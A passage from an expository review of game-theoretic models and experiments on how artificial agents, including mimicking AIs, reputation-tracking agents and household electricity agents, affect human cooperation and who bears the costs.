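| Rule for the AI | Each person earns at r = 2 | AI's owner earns at r = 2 | Each person earns at r = 3 | AI's owner earns at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
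| Always contributes | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Set by the player | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Mimics the player | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

People contribute in only one of these cases, with a mimicking AI at r = 3. At r = 2, they don't contribute even with a mimicking AI, and they would be better off with one that always contributes, at its owner's expense. Michigan State University's *Study asks* describes the second rule as making the situation worse. But the preprint reports an unchanged threshold, and people in the table earn more under this rule than the zero they would earn without AIs, while the AIs' owners lose.

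Even owners of AIs that always contribute can gain if the group has enough such AIs. With two in a group of five at r = 3, each owner earns 0.2, which is an absolute gain but not a relative one, since each of the three free-riders earns 1.2. Neither owner has a reason to continue, because switching to withholding would raise that owner's earnings to 0.6.

### Why mimicry lowers the threshold

If the central player contributes, so do the ρk mimicking AIs in the group. If the player withholds, they withhold as well. Let n now be the number of contributors among the people in the group other than the central player. The player's earnings are

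$$\text{contribute: } \frac{r(1+\rho k+n)}{k+1}-1 \qquad \text{withhold: } \frac{rn}{k+1}$$

Contributing is at least as good when r(1 + ρk)/(k + 1) ≥ 1, or

$$r \ge \frac{k+1}{\rho k+1}$$

For groups of five, the threshold is 5 without AIs, 2.5 at ρ = 0.25, 1.67 at ρ = 0.5 and 1 at ρ = 1. The first AI lowers the threshold the most, halving it, because a player who pays for one contribution now causes two. Hintze and Adami's simulations confirm the formula.

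The number of cooperators cancels, as it does in the game without AIs, because every contribution adds the same amount to everyone's share, however many other contributions there are. Adami nevertheless writes that this was a bit of a surprise in *Can an AI agent make you play nice?* (2024), his blog post about the study.

The formula is another form of the c/b threshold for Discriminatory AIs. Each contributor loses c = 1 − r/(k + 1) on net and gives the others b = kr/(k + 1) in total. Putting these into ρ ≥ c/b and solving for r gives the mimicry threshold. At r = 3 in a group of five, c is 0.4 and b is 2.4, so mimics need to make up at least one sixth of the neighbours.

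Mimicry works by creating assortment. If a share x of people contribute, each neighbour of a contributor contributes with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)x, while each neighbour of someone who withholds contributes with probability (1 − ρ)x, a difference of ρ. The resulting condition is Hamilton's rule from biology, with ρ in place of relatedness. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* gives the rule as the cost of helping being less than the benefit times the relatedness between helper and recipient.

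The tit-for-tat players in the first section needed a cluster of their own kind to have this advantage. With mimicking AIs, even a lone contributor has it, so there is no invasion barrier. Above the threshold, contributing can spread from a single person to everyone.

### An AI that mirrors several people at once

The formula assumes that every AI in the group mirrors the same person. The simulation ensures this by scoring one central player at a time. But in an ordinary group everybody chooses and earns at once, and an AI can't mirror both a contributor and a free-rider.

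Suppose instead that each AI copies the average contribution of the people in its group. With m AIs and h people, each unit a person contributes raises the AIs' total contribution by m/h. A person does at least as well by contributing as by withholding if r(1 + m/h)/(h + m) ≥ 1, which simplifies to r ≥ h, so the threshold is the number of people in the group. In a group of five, the threshold is 4 with one AI and 3 with two, compared with 2.5 and 1.67 in Hintze and Adami's formula. Mimicry still lowers the threshold, but only as much as removing the AIs and playing in a smaller group would.

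The gap widens as groups grow. If a quarter of a very large group are mimics that all follow one person, the formula puts the threshold at about 4. If the mimics follow the average, the threshold is three quarters of the group's size. A hundred drivers on a road are closer to the second case, unless each AI can respond to one driver at a time.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment that included a bot of this kind. Three people and a bot played ten rounds with a multiplier of 1.5. In some groups the bot matched the group's average contribution from the previous round, in others it always contributed everything, and in the rest it always contributed nothing. The bot's rule made no significant difference to what the 236 participants contributed. The calculation above predicts the same result for selfish players, because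 the matching bot makes contributing worthwhile for them only if the multiplier is at least 3. Participants also saw only the group's total and weren't told the bot's rule, so the experiment is a weak test of mimicry that people can recognise.

### What the agent must know

Because the game is one-shot, Hintze and Adami set the AI's probability of contributing equal to the central player's. This requires information about the player's disposition, though not the actual move. Adami points out in the blog post that people aren't labeled as cooperators or defectors.

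Errors weaken the effect gradually, as they do with Discriminatory AIs. When half the neighbours are AIs, the threshold rises from 1.67 to 1.92 at an error rate of 10% and to 2.5 at 25%.

When the game is repeated, the AI can copy the central player's last move. If each round has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the threshold at ρ = 0.5 is 1.79, only slightly higher than with perfect foresight. The information problem is therefore much less serious when people meet repeatedly and an AI can tell them apart.

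The same inequality appears in a theory that involves only people. In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) consider a person who plans to contribute but is thinking about withholding. The person believes that each other player has a probability α of detecting the change of plan and withholding in response, and will otherwise contribute. Contributing is then rational if the mimicry condition holds with α in place of ρ. A group of people who each detect half of all planned defections would therefore have the same effect as a group in which half the neighbours are perfect mimics.

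In Capraro and Halpern's theory, only the person's belief about being detected matters, whether or not others detect anything. An AI's mimicry will therefore work on people who weigh their options only if they know about it, and a false reputation for mimicry could work just as well until somebody tested it. People who copy successful neighbours don't need to know the rule, because they can see that contributors around them earn more.

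### Who pays for the mimics

A mimicking AI matches the player's contribution with somebody else's money. With two mimics in the group, every 1 the player gives is matched by 2. Fundraisers use a similar device when a donor promises to match other people's gifts, which lowers the effective price of giving (Epperson, 2019).

An owner who receives an equal share of the fund gets something back, unlike a charity's matching donor. A mimic that contributes when the player does earns the same as the player, so both break even at the threshold multiplier and, above it, earn more than if the player and the mimics all withheld. An owner who receives no share loses the full amount of the match.

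Even owners who receive a share would do better with an AI that withholds, as long as the other mimics keep people contributing. At r = 3 in a group of five, withholding leaves an owner 0.4 better off each time. The simulation leaves this out because its AIs are fixed agents. If mimics were delegated agents, their owners would gradually replace them with free-riding AIs until the fraction of mimics fell below one sixth, and then people would stop contributing too.

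Hintze and Adami suggest that governments could require AIs to mimic. That would solve the owners' problem while the requirement was enforced, but, as with Discriminatory AIs, the cooperation would end once the AIs were removed.

### When a group has to reach a target

Fixed contributors can change people's incentives if the group needs to reach a target. In a *collective-risk game*, each player starts with some money and decides whether to give up part of it. If enough players contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If too few do, everyone loses everything with some probability. A player's contribution affects whether the group reaches the target only when the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short.

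*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) studies groups of six in which at least three must contribute. Each player starts with 1, and contributing costs 0.1. Some members are agents with a fixed probability p of contributing, and the others come from a population of 100 people who copy each other by the Fermi rule. Within a group, either all the agents contribute or none do.

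In a group of four people and two agents that always contribute, one person's contribution is enough to reach the target, but the agents can't reach it alone. The table compares this group with the same four people without agents, who still need three contributors. It shows the outcomes that Terrucha and colleagues' payoffs produce in a very large population without random switching.

| Risk of loss if the group fails | Group | People who contribute | Groups that reach the target | People's average earnings |
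|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | four people | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 20% | with two agents | 21% | 60% | 0.90 |
| 90% | four people | 96% | 99% | 0.90 |
| 90% | with two agents | 52% | 95% | 0.90 |

(At 90% risk, the four people reach the state in the table only if more than about 22% of the population contributes at the start. Otherwise contributions die out.)

At low risk, people contribute alongside the agents because one person's contribution can now decide whether the group succeeds. At high risk, they cut back because they would have contributed anyway and fewer of them are now needed. Terrucha and colleagues found the same pattern, including the slightly lower success at high risk. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language-model agents in this kind of game, summarizes this result as adaptive players compensating for the agents' effort, but omits the low-risk case.

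When the risk is high, people contribute much less and groups fail more often, but the money saved on contributions makes up for the extra failures. Terrucha and colleagues point to an earlier experiment, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, in which groups of three agents and three people succeeded no more often than groups of six people, but the people in the mixed groups contributed less and earned more.

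A group of three people and three agents needs no contributions from the people when the agents contribute, but needs all three people when they don't. At 90% risk, if the agents never contribute, a person gains by contributing only when more than 33% of people do. That share rises to 47% if the agents contribute half the time and to 75% if they contribute 80% of the time. Within a range of intermediate reliability, the agents contribute often enough to discourage people but too rarely to replace them, and Terrucha and colleagues found that groups in this range do worse than groups with very unreliable agents.

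When there were four agents and two people, the people never contributed. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the people relied too much on the agents and could have succeeded more often by contributing a little. But contributing can't help in their equations, because the agents act as a block. If the agents contribute, the group succeeds without the people, and if they don't, two people can't reach the target of three. If each agent instead contributed independently half the time, exactly two of the four would contribute in 37.5% of groups, and one person's contribution would then be enough to reach the target. The first person to contribute would gain from doing so whenever the risk was above 27%.

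The agents' effect also depends on whether they join a group or replace people in it. Two people alone can never reach a target of three, so adding four agents that sometimes contribute always raises their success. But if four unreliable agents replace people in a group of six, success at high risk can fall sharply. Terrucha and colleagues consider the comparison with two people more useful, because they think mixed teams should enhance human work, not replace it. An employer who is cutting staff would need the comparison with six people.

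Since the effect of agents depends so much on the risk, people or agents that can estimate the risk may do better. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) adds players who pay to find out how large the risk is, then decide whether to contribute based on how much risk they tolerate. If they tolerate little risk, contributions and group success are higher than when all players are unconditional contributors or defectors.

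If the agents are later withdrawn, the outcome depends on how much people have cut back. In the group of four people and two agents at 90% risk, 52% of people still contribute, which is above the 22% needed for contributions to recover without the agents. In the group of three people and three fully reliable agents, none of the people contribute. Without the agents, a third of the population would have to start contributing before doing so benefited any of them, and most groups would go on missing the target for a long time. In the group of four people and two agents at 20% risk, people would stop contributing, because it is never worthwhile without the agents.

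## An artificial agent in a population that relies on reputation

The Discriminatory AIs in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma always predicted correctly what a stranger would do. A real agent would more likely rely on the stranger's reputation. In *indirect reciprocity*, people help those in good standing and gain good standing by helping, so others may help them later. Unlike tit for tat, this doesn't require the same two people to meet again.

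Models of indirect reciprocity usually use a one-sided donation game, in which one player, the donor, decides whether to help the other, the recipient. Observers then rate the donor good or bad using a *social norm*, a rule based on what the donor did and, in most cases, on the recipient's rating. All four norms in the table rate a donor good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing to, but they differ in how they rate a donor whose recipient is bad.

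| Norm | Helping someone bad is | Refusing someone bad is |
|---|---|---|
| Image Score | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |

Each person always helps, always refuses, or helps only those they rate good. People who follow the third strategy are called *discriminators*.

### A few agents among people who share their ratings

In *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2024) put artificial agents with fixed strategies into a population of 100 in which all ratings are public. The other members copy each other by the Fermi rule and can also copy the agents. With b = 2c and no agents, nearly everyone defects. Replacing four of the 100 with agents that discriminate produces much more cooperation under Image Score, Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Under Simple Standing or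 Stern Judging, getting almost everyone to cooperate requires about 5% of the population to be agents at b = 2c and about 15% at b = 1.1c.

Four agents alone are far too few to make discriminating profitable. In a very large population with shared ratings and no errors, discriminators do better than defectors under these two norms only if they make up more than c/b of the population, which is half when b = 2c. The agents probably work by keeping the strategy from dying out, so that chance and copying can raise its share above that threshold. When Pires and Santos stopped people from copying the agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern.

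Other fixed strategies did badly. People exploited agents that always helped and cooperated about as much as before. A small share of agents that always refused to help destroyed cooperation under every norm, even when b was large.

The agents' effect also depended on how people rated them. If everyone always rated the discriminating agents good, cooperation rose even under Shunning, where the agents otherwise had little effect. If everyone always rated them bad, a few agents still helped, but larger numbers reduced cooperation, partly because the agents then refused to help each other.

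### Why private ratings cause trouble

Public ratings require a central record or very efficient gossip. Suppose instead that people keep their own ratings. Ana once saw Carl refuse someone and rates him bad, while Ben rates him good. When Ana refuses to help Carl, she is following Simple Standing correctly, but Ben sees her refuse a good person and now rates her bad. If Ben later refuses Ana, anyone who still rates her good will rate him bad. Researchers call this problem the *punishment dilemma*. Discriminators have to refuse defectors to make defection unprofitable, but each refusal can damage their own reputations.

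Small errors are enough to make disagreements about reputations spread. Suppose everyone discriminates, 1% of intended help fails and observers get 1% of ratings wrong. Under Simple Standing, people rate 98% of the others good if they share their ratings and 88% if they don't. Under Stern Judging, the figure falls from 98% with shared ratings to 50% without them, where a rating carries no information. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes the same spread of disagreements for the "leading eight", the norms that sustain cooperation well when ratings are public.

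Private ratings also make it harder for cooperation to enter. Under Simple Standing, with b = 3c and very rare errors, discriminators must exceed a third of the population to do better than defectors when ratings are public, and half when ratings are private.

### One agent that everybody meets

Pires and Santos (2025) studied private ratings in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*. They fixed the number of agents at one, alongside 100 people, and varied τ, the probability that a person's next interaction is with the agent. People can no longer copy the agent, so it can affect them only through payoffs and reputations.

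"Single" here means a chatbot-like service or a set of machines that share one record. At τ = 1/3, the agent has about 33 times as many interactions as any one person.

The agent rates people by the same norm they use for each other. In the main version, though, people rate the agent by Image Score, because research on moral judgment suggests people judge machines by what they do and other humans more by their intentions.

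There is some evidence that people give machines reputations. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, had 116 children aged 8 to 10 watch a robot play a game with another child and then play with it themselves. Of the children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who had seen it defect. But the game was a stag hunt, in which a child risked three LEGO bricks to gain two more. A child who cared only about bricks should cooperate if the robot was more than 60% likely to cooperate, and the robot's last move is good evidence of how likely that is. The experiment therefore shows that children use a robot's record, but it doesn't show that they would give up bricks to reward the robot.

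Without the agent, cooperation in the 2025 model is close to zero under every norm except Image Score, where it stays below 65%. Adding a discriminating agent raises cooperation under all four norms. Pires and Santos found that a little contact with this agent is enough for very high cooperation under Simple Standing. Under Shunning and Stern Judging, it takes considerably more contact before cooperation jumps to almost universal levels. An agent that always helps lowers cooperation under Image Score and Simple Standing and usually changes nothing under the other two norms. An agent that always refuses lowers cooperation in most cases.

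### How the agent changes people's standing

In a population of defectors under Simple Standing, people rate one another good about half the time. An observer who rates the recipient bad counts a refusal to help as justified, so defectors can be mistaken for discriminators.

Some of the agent's evidence lacks this ambiguity. Its records always list the agent as good, so refusing to help it counts as bad and helping it counts as good, whatever the norm. If half of all interactions are with the agent, it rates only a third of the defectors good, but it rates all unconditional cooperators good. It helps those it rates good. If enough interactions are with the agent, cooperators earn more than defectors, and others copy the cooperators.

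People's own opinions don't necessarily improve at this stage. While most people defect, the agent refuses to help most of them, and people who judge it only by its actions often rate it as bad. Under Stern Judging, helping the agent can then damage the helper's reputation. Pires and Santos found that, before the jump to cooperation, more contact lowered people's ratings of unconditional cooperators and raised their ratings of defectors.

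Once most people cooperate, the agent helps nearly everyone, and nearly everyone rates it good. Everyone deals with the agent regularly, and because observers agree that it is good, they all rate a person bad for refusing to help it. If Ana then refuses to help that person, Ben probably also rates the person bad and accepts her refusal as justified. Discriminators can therefore refuse to help defectors without losing help from others.

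Cooperation can rise without more agreement among people. Under Shunning, disagreement increased as cooperation rose, because people had previously agreed that almost everybody was bad. In another version, people rated the agent by the same norm as everyone else. Under Stern Judging, cooperation then spread at an even lower b/c than before, although people's ratings of each other stayed at about 50%. The agent's ability to reward cooperators must therefore account for much of the increase in cooperation, at least under this norm. Aligned opinions add to the effect where they occur, most clearly under Simple Standing.

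### How much contact the agent needs

A lone person who always helps in a population of defectors pays c each time and gets help only from the agent. This person does better than the defectors if

$$\tau \times g > \frac{c}{b}$$

where g is how much likelier the agent is to rate the cooperator good than to rate a defector good. The table follows from the 2025 model's equations with errors left out.

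| Norm | g | Contact needed if b = 3c | Contact needed if b = 5c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| Simple Standing | 1/(2 − τ) | 50% | 33% |
| Shunning | τ | 58% | 45% |
| Stern Judging | τ/(2 − τ) | 67% | 54% |

Under Image Score, this is the c/b threshold for Discriminatory AIs, except that it applies to contact rather than to their share of the population. Simple Standing requires more contact because some defectors look justified. Under Shunning, cooperators lose standing whenever they help a defector, so only their help to the agent counts in their favour. Both problems occur under Stern Judging.

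Cooperation takes less contact with the agent to maintain than to start. When everyone always helps, the agent gives a lone defector a bad rating under all four norms, so cooperation holds if τ exceeds c/b. With b = 3c and 50% contact under Stern Judging, for example, a population of defectors and a population of cooperators would both tend to stay as they are. This explains why cooperation appears so suddenly under the stricter norms.

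The table's figures are for a lone cooperator. A finite population can change at lower contact, because people occasionally switch strategy at random. Human discriminators also help the agent keep defectors out. Under Simple Standing, a cooperative population in which a share d of people discriminate resists defectors if τ + (1 − τ)d exceeds c/b. With b = 3c, a third of people have to discriminate without an agent, but only a sixth at 20% contact. This is probably why so little contact has such a large effect under this norm.

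### Who pays, and what happens if the agent leaves

Everyone who cooperates in the final state earns about b − c per round of giving and receiving, compared with roughly nothing before. The agent's owner may bear a loss during the transition. Under Simple Standing with 20% contact, the agent initially helps 44% of the defectors it meets and gets nothing back. Under Image Score, it gives them almost no help. After the transition, people help the agent too, but the model's results don't include the agent's earnings.

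The people in the final state are mostly unconditional cooperators, with some discriminators among them. Pires and Santos describe this as people delegating discrimination to the agent. This makes the population dependent on the agent. If the operator withdrew it when b = 3c and fewer than a third of people discriminated, defectors would do better than cooperators and spread again, because too few people would still be checking whom they help.

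A population could also reduce disagreement without an artificial agent. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes finer ratings than good and bad, so that one disputed act does less damage. Nautilus' *How We Decide Who Deserves Our Help* (2026) reports on a model in which observers also update their opinion of the recipient, so if Ben helps Charlie, Alice thinks better of Charlie as well. This brings private opinions closer together. Of more than a million combinations of norms, 61 were stable and highly cooperative, and all 61 included such an update. The danger is that people treat someone badly just because others do.

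### What could break the effect

Noise weakens the agent's rewards. Under Image Score, it also raises both the amount of contact needed and the threshold for Discriminatory AIs. In the 2024 model with public ratings, cooperation under Simple Standing and Stern Judging held up until error rates were fairly high, then dropped sharply. Error rates of about 1% were enough to affect cooperation under Image Score and Shunning.

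Disagreement among agents could be more damaging. The 2025 model assumes that all copies of the agent share the same rating of each person, even when that rating is wrong. If several companies ran agents with separate records, one agent could refuse to help a person whom another agent rated good, and the other agent would then lower its rating of the one that refused, just as Ben did with Ana. This matters less under Image Score, because the recipient's rating doesn't affect how a refusal is judged.

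Different language models apply different norms. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 43,200 short descriptions of people helping or refusing to help to 21 models that have since been superseded. Nearly all the models agreed on how to judge these people when the recipient had a good reputation, but they disagreed when the recipient had a bad one. Most models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging.

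Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that took all their ratings from one such norm. With public ratings and b = 5c, cooperation was about 96% for norms near Stern Judging, 75% near Simple Standing, 51% near Image Score and 24% near Shunning. With private ratings, Llama's norm went from best to worst, with almost no cooperation, while the norm of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to Image Score, still sustained cooperation fairly well. A developer therefore can't choose a good norm without knowing whether other agents will share its agent's ratings.

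An owner can also change the norm, deliberately or not. When Pires and colleagues told models that their ratings could influence people and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards Image Score. Image Score is sensible when ratings are private, but with public ratings it would produce less cooperation than Simple Standing. Nearly all the models also rated donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested.

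Besides being unfair, a bias against one group can remove its members' reason to cooperate. If the agent rates them bad whatever they do, g is zero for them, no matter how much contact they have with it. They may then defect, which would seem to confirm the bias. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, studied two groups with public ratings and found that norms which judge dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups can lead to either fair or unfair cooperation. They also found that a defecting majority makes it impossible for the minority to sustain cooperation even among themselves, while a defecting minority doesn't have this effect on the majority. An agent biased against a majority group could therefore end cooperation in both that group and the minority it was meant to favour.

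## Household agents that take turns using cheap electricity

An agent that keeps a record of everyone it meets can reward the people who cooperate. A household's electricity agent usually can't, because it sees the neighbourhood's total power use and cost, but not when each neighbour used power. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) designed a cooperative agent that needs only the total use and cost, and asked whether the first households to adopt it end up worse off.

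The dilemma comes from how electricity markets set prices. The grid operator buys from the cheapest generators first, then from more expensive ones as demand grows, so a household that switches on an appliance at a busy hour raises the price for everyone. In the model, a household pays for its power and also bears an inconvenience cost for every hour its agent moves an appliance from the preferred time. An agent that minimises only its own household's costs ignores the effect on other people's bills.

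### A game in which somebody has to wait

In the smallest example, two households have one appliance each and prefer the same hour. Their costs total 1000 if both use that hour and 800 under the best schedule, which gives them different hours. Each would like the other to switch hours.

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia reduce this to a game with a daily choice between running the appliance at the preferred time and running it at another time. The table shows the cost to one household.

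| | Neighbour runs at the preferred time | Neighbour runs away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Household runs at the preferred time | 1 | 0 |
| Household runs away from it | 1 + p | 2 + p |

Here p measures inconvenience as what a household loses by moving when its neighbour stays. The 0 must stand for the cheapest outcome on a rescaled measure, since it can't mean free electricity. A 25% saving on this scale is therefore not a 25% smaller bill.

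If the households play only once, both choose the preferred time. Each pays 1 rather than 1 + p if the other also chooses that time, and 0 rather than 2 + p if the other waits. Together they pay 2, but they would pay only 1 + p if one of them waited, so there is a dilemma whenever p is below 1. If both waited, they would crowd the other hour and pay 2 + p each, the worst result of all, so the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation here means that exactly one household waits, and a household will agree to wait only if the other waits next time.

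### Copying the neighbour

Suppose the households play again the next day with probability δ. A household can then play tit for tat, doing each day whatever the neighbour did the day before. If both do this, and one starts at the preferred time while the other starts away from it, they swap times every day from then on.

The household that waits first pays 1 + p on the first day, nothing on the second, 1 + p on the third, and so on. Its expected total is (1 + p)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …), or (1 + p)/(1 − δ²). Dividing by the expected number of days, 1/(1 − δ), gives the average daily cost:

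$$\text{waits first: } \frac{1+p}{1+\delta} \qquad \text{waits second: } \frac{\delta(1+p)}{1+\delta}$$

Both households must be better off taking turns than insisting on the preferred time. The first would otherwise pay 1, so it gains only if p is less than δ. The second could exploit a neighbour who opens by waiting, paying nothing on the first day and 1 on every later day. That averages δ, so taking turns is again cheaper only if p is less than δ. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia show that turn-taking is stable when this condition holds, so a few households that try one of the other strategies do worse and disappear.

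Despite that stability, mistakes disrupt tit for tat here too. If one household forgets its turn to wait, both stay at the preferred time, and if one waits by accident, both keep waiting at 2 + p a day, until another mistake breaks the pattern. A pair of copiers that makes occasional errors over a very long relationship spends equal time in each of the four combinations in the table. This costs an average of 1 + p/2 per day, more than if neither had ever cooperated. Even with δ = 0.95, p = 0.5 and a 1% chance of error per household per day, the average saving falls from 25% to about 4%. An agent for real homes would need a way to restart, such as tossing a coin whenever both households have used the same hour.

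### An internal reward for cooperating

Household agents may not take turns even when they could. Constant congestion is also an equilibrium, because a household gains nothing by waiting for a neighbour who never waits in return. Agents that learn from their own costs often end up in this equilibrium.

To change this, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia used *reward shaping*, which means adding something to the reward that an agent learns from. The extra reward is a number inside the software, and no household receives any money. The agent gets it when three conditions hold together:

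- It has paid a cost of cooperation. This is the difference between what its schedule cost and what the cheapest possible reply to everyone else's demand would have cost, provided that the deviation lowered prices for others.
- Its own cost is below average.
- The population's cost is below average too.

The first condition identifies an agent that gave something up, and the other two suggest that someone reciprocated. The reward equals the cost of cooperation multiplied by a large constant, Ω, and divided by the agent's total cost over the episode. The agent can calculate all of this from total demand and prices, without knowing anything about the neighbours' appliances or preferences.

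In the learning simulations, an episode lasts two days, just long enough for each household to wait once. Two agents with one appliance each learned to alternate, and their total cost dropped noticeably. With two appliances each, there are two equilibria, one of which is the best outcome for the two households together. Ordinary learners tended towards the worse equilibrium, while agents with the extra reward found the better one more often. The simulations use real data, including Australian household consumption and 396 days of generators' bids, but include only two agents.

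Two households are an easy case for this design because an agent can subtract its own consumption from total demand to learn what its one neighbour did. Among a hundred households, an agent could tell from total demand that somebody had cut back, but not who. Any reward for waiting would then be spread over everyone, much as a mimicking AI in a public goods game has less influence when it follows the group's average. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia list larger populations as future work.

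### Which equilibrium the agents reach

In the simplified game, each household has three strategies: always run at the preferred time, start at the preferred time and then copy the neighbour, or start at another time and then copy the neighbour. The modified game adds a reward for taking turns, which subtracts Ω(1 − δ) from both households' costs. As long as p is below δ, the reward does not change the *pure equilibria*, in which each household sticks to one strategy. These are permanent congestion and two forms of turn-taking, which differ in which household waits first.

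The change affects how easily the agents reach turn-taking. An agent that waits first may face a neighbour who never returns the favour, in which case its average cost is 1 + p(1 − δ). Suppose p = 0.5 and nobody in the other population starts by waiting. Based on actual costs, waiting first is worthwhile at δ = 0.51 only if fewer than 2.6% of the neighbours always insist on their preferred time. At δ = 0.95, it is worthwhile with up to 90% insisting. With Ω = 100, agents will wait first in both cases unless more than 99.5% insist.

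Perera, de Nijs and Garcia ran the replicator dynamics 1,000 times with these values, using two populations whose members meet only members of the other. With the extra reward, the populations converged to turn-taking at both δ = 0.51 and δ = 0.95. Without it, they had ended up in congestion at δ = 0.51. One population always ended up waiting first, and it was equally likely to be either one.

The saving was about 25%, as the two costs above imply. They add up to 1 + p for any δ, so with p = 0.5 their average is 0.75, compared with 1 under congestion. δ affects only how the households divide the saving.

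### Whether early adopters lose

To test partial adoption, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia gave one population the extra reward and left the other with its ordinary costs. They consider a scheme resilient to non-adopters, and so able to enter the market, if non-adopters don't raise adopters' costs. They report that both groups pay less than they would if nobody had adopted, and that non-adopters gain more when δ is low.

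In the terms used for the other cases, entry resilience requires an absolute gain, or at least no absolute loss, but not a relative gain. The table shows how much the distinction matters at p = 0.5 when the adopter waits first.

| δ | Adopter pays | Non-adopter pays | Adopter's absolute gain | Adopter's relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
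| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

At δ = 0.51, nearly the whole benefit goes to the household that didn't adopt. The adopter saves less than 1% and would save nothing if the agent cost anything to buy. At δ = 0.95, the two households share the benefit almost equally. (Congestion on roads can also put unequal burdens on people who would all gain from spreading out.)

Adopters will usually be the ones who wait first, though they don't have to be. At δ = 0.51, with everyone copying their neighbours, a non-adopter gains by waiting first only if fewer than 0.3% of the adopters do so. An agent with the extra reward will wait first as long as fewer than 49% of the non-adopters do. At δ = 0.95, these limits are about 12% and 44%, so the roles are less one-sided. The reward makes the agent more willing to wait first, and waiting first is a bigger sacrifice at low δ.

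Perera, de Nijs and Garcia describe the non-adopters' advantage as free-riding, but it is a mild kind. A non-adopter that takes turns waits every second day like everyone else, and its only advantage is that it waits second. That advantage matters a lot if the relationship may end tomorrow, but very little if it will last for months.

Neighbours on the same grid usually stay neighbours for a long time. A δ of 0.51 means that they interact for about two days on average, which seems too short for households that run a dishwasher every evening. But δ can also represent patience, and Perera, de Nijs and Garcia point out that consumers' patience is limited. A household that gives up on a new gadget after three bad days acts as if δ were low.

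The averages also assume that non-adopters have already learned to take turns. Suppose half of them copy their neighbours and half always insist on the preferred time. At δ = 0.51, an adopter who waits first then pays 1.12 on average, an absolute loss of 12%. The insisting neighbours have hardly any reason to change, because taking turns would save them only 0.003, a difference that people who copy each other with β = 1 would practically never notice. At δ = 0.95, taking turns would save the insisting neighbours 0.22, and the adopter pays only 0.90 even before any of them change.

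### When the inconvenience exceeds δ

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia give no lower limit on δ for the advantage to adopters, and they report that agents with the extra reward converge to cooperation even when δ is extremely low. The costs, however, imply a lower limit of p. For example, at p = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, a household that waits first and then takes turns pays 1.15, more than the 1 it would pay under congestion, while the other household pays 0.35.

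If both populations have the extra reward, they can still settle into this arrangement. The average cost is still 0.75, so a plot of average costs shows a 25% saving. But half of the households are 15% worse off than if nobody had adopted, and their agents keep waiting only because the internal reward outweighs the loss. An owner who compared electricity bills would have good reason to switch the agent off. The reward has also added an equilibrium here, since turn-taking isn't an equilibrium under the households' actual costs when p exceeds δ.

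If only one population adopts, turn-taking doesn't last. Against an agent that opens by waiting, a non-adopter pays 0.35 if it takes turns and 0.30 if it always insists on its preferred time, so non-adopters learn to insist. An agent that opens by waiting for one of them then pays 1.35. Once almost nobody reciprocates, the agents stop waiting first and everyone pays 1 again. Adopters therefore lose in the meantime and gain nothing afterwards. Entry is resilient in this game only when p is below δ, and comfortably resilient only when p is well below δ.

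The same research group had earlier built agents that did better than their partners. *Learning to cooperate against ensembles of diverse opponents* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2023) describes agents whose internal reward came from predicting how a self-interested opponent would eventually respond to their behaviour. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.95, these agents drew ordinary learners into cooperation and earned slightly more than the reward for mutual cooperation, because they sometimes got away with defecting. When 10 newcomers that nearly always defected joined 20 such agents, the newcomers exploited them at first, but the agents switched to tit for tat and kept cooperating with one another. The household agents of 2026 have no comparable way to put pressure on a neighbour, and Perera, de Nijs and Garcia acknowledge that these agents don't actively try to steer others towards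 cooperation.

### Adopters and non-adopters on the same street

In the test of partial adoption, adopters deal only with non-adopters, and non-adopters only with adopters. The share of adopters within one population never varies, so the test can't show what happens when 5% or 50% of a street has the agent. Perera, de Nijs and Garcia also didn't run a mix of adopters and non-adopters in the full learning simulation, which has realistic prices and appliances.

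When all households belong to one population, pairs that meet at random have no group membership to settle who waits first. With two populations, one can become the group that starts by waiting. If each household in a single population always uses one of the two copying strategies, the replicator dynamics lead to a mixture in which some pairs take turns, some are stuck in congestion and some both wait forever. Without the extra reward, at δ = 0.95 and p = 0.5, about 12% of households start by waiting and the average cost is 0.97. Adding the reward, which saves 25% when there are two populations, raises the average cost to 1.16 because 44% of households now start by waiting and too many of them meet each other.

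The remedy is cheap. Two agents could draw lots, or the one with the lower meter number could wait first. Suppose adopters do this with each other and wait first when they meet a non-adopter, who then takes turns. Two non-adopters stay in congestion. If a share x of households adopts, then on average

$$\text{adopters pay } \frac{1+p}{2}\,x+\frac{1+p}{1+\delta}(1-x) \qquad \text{non-adopters pay } \frac{\delta(1+p)}{1+\delta}\,x+(1-x)$$

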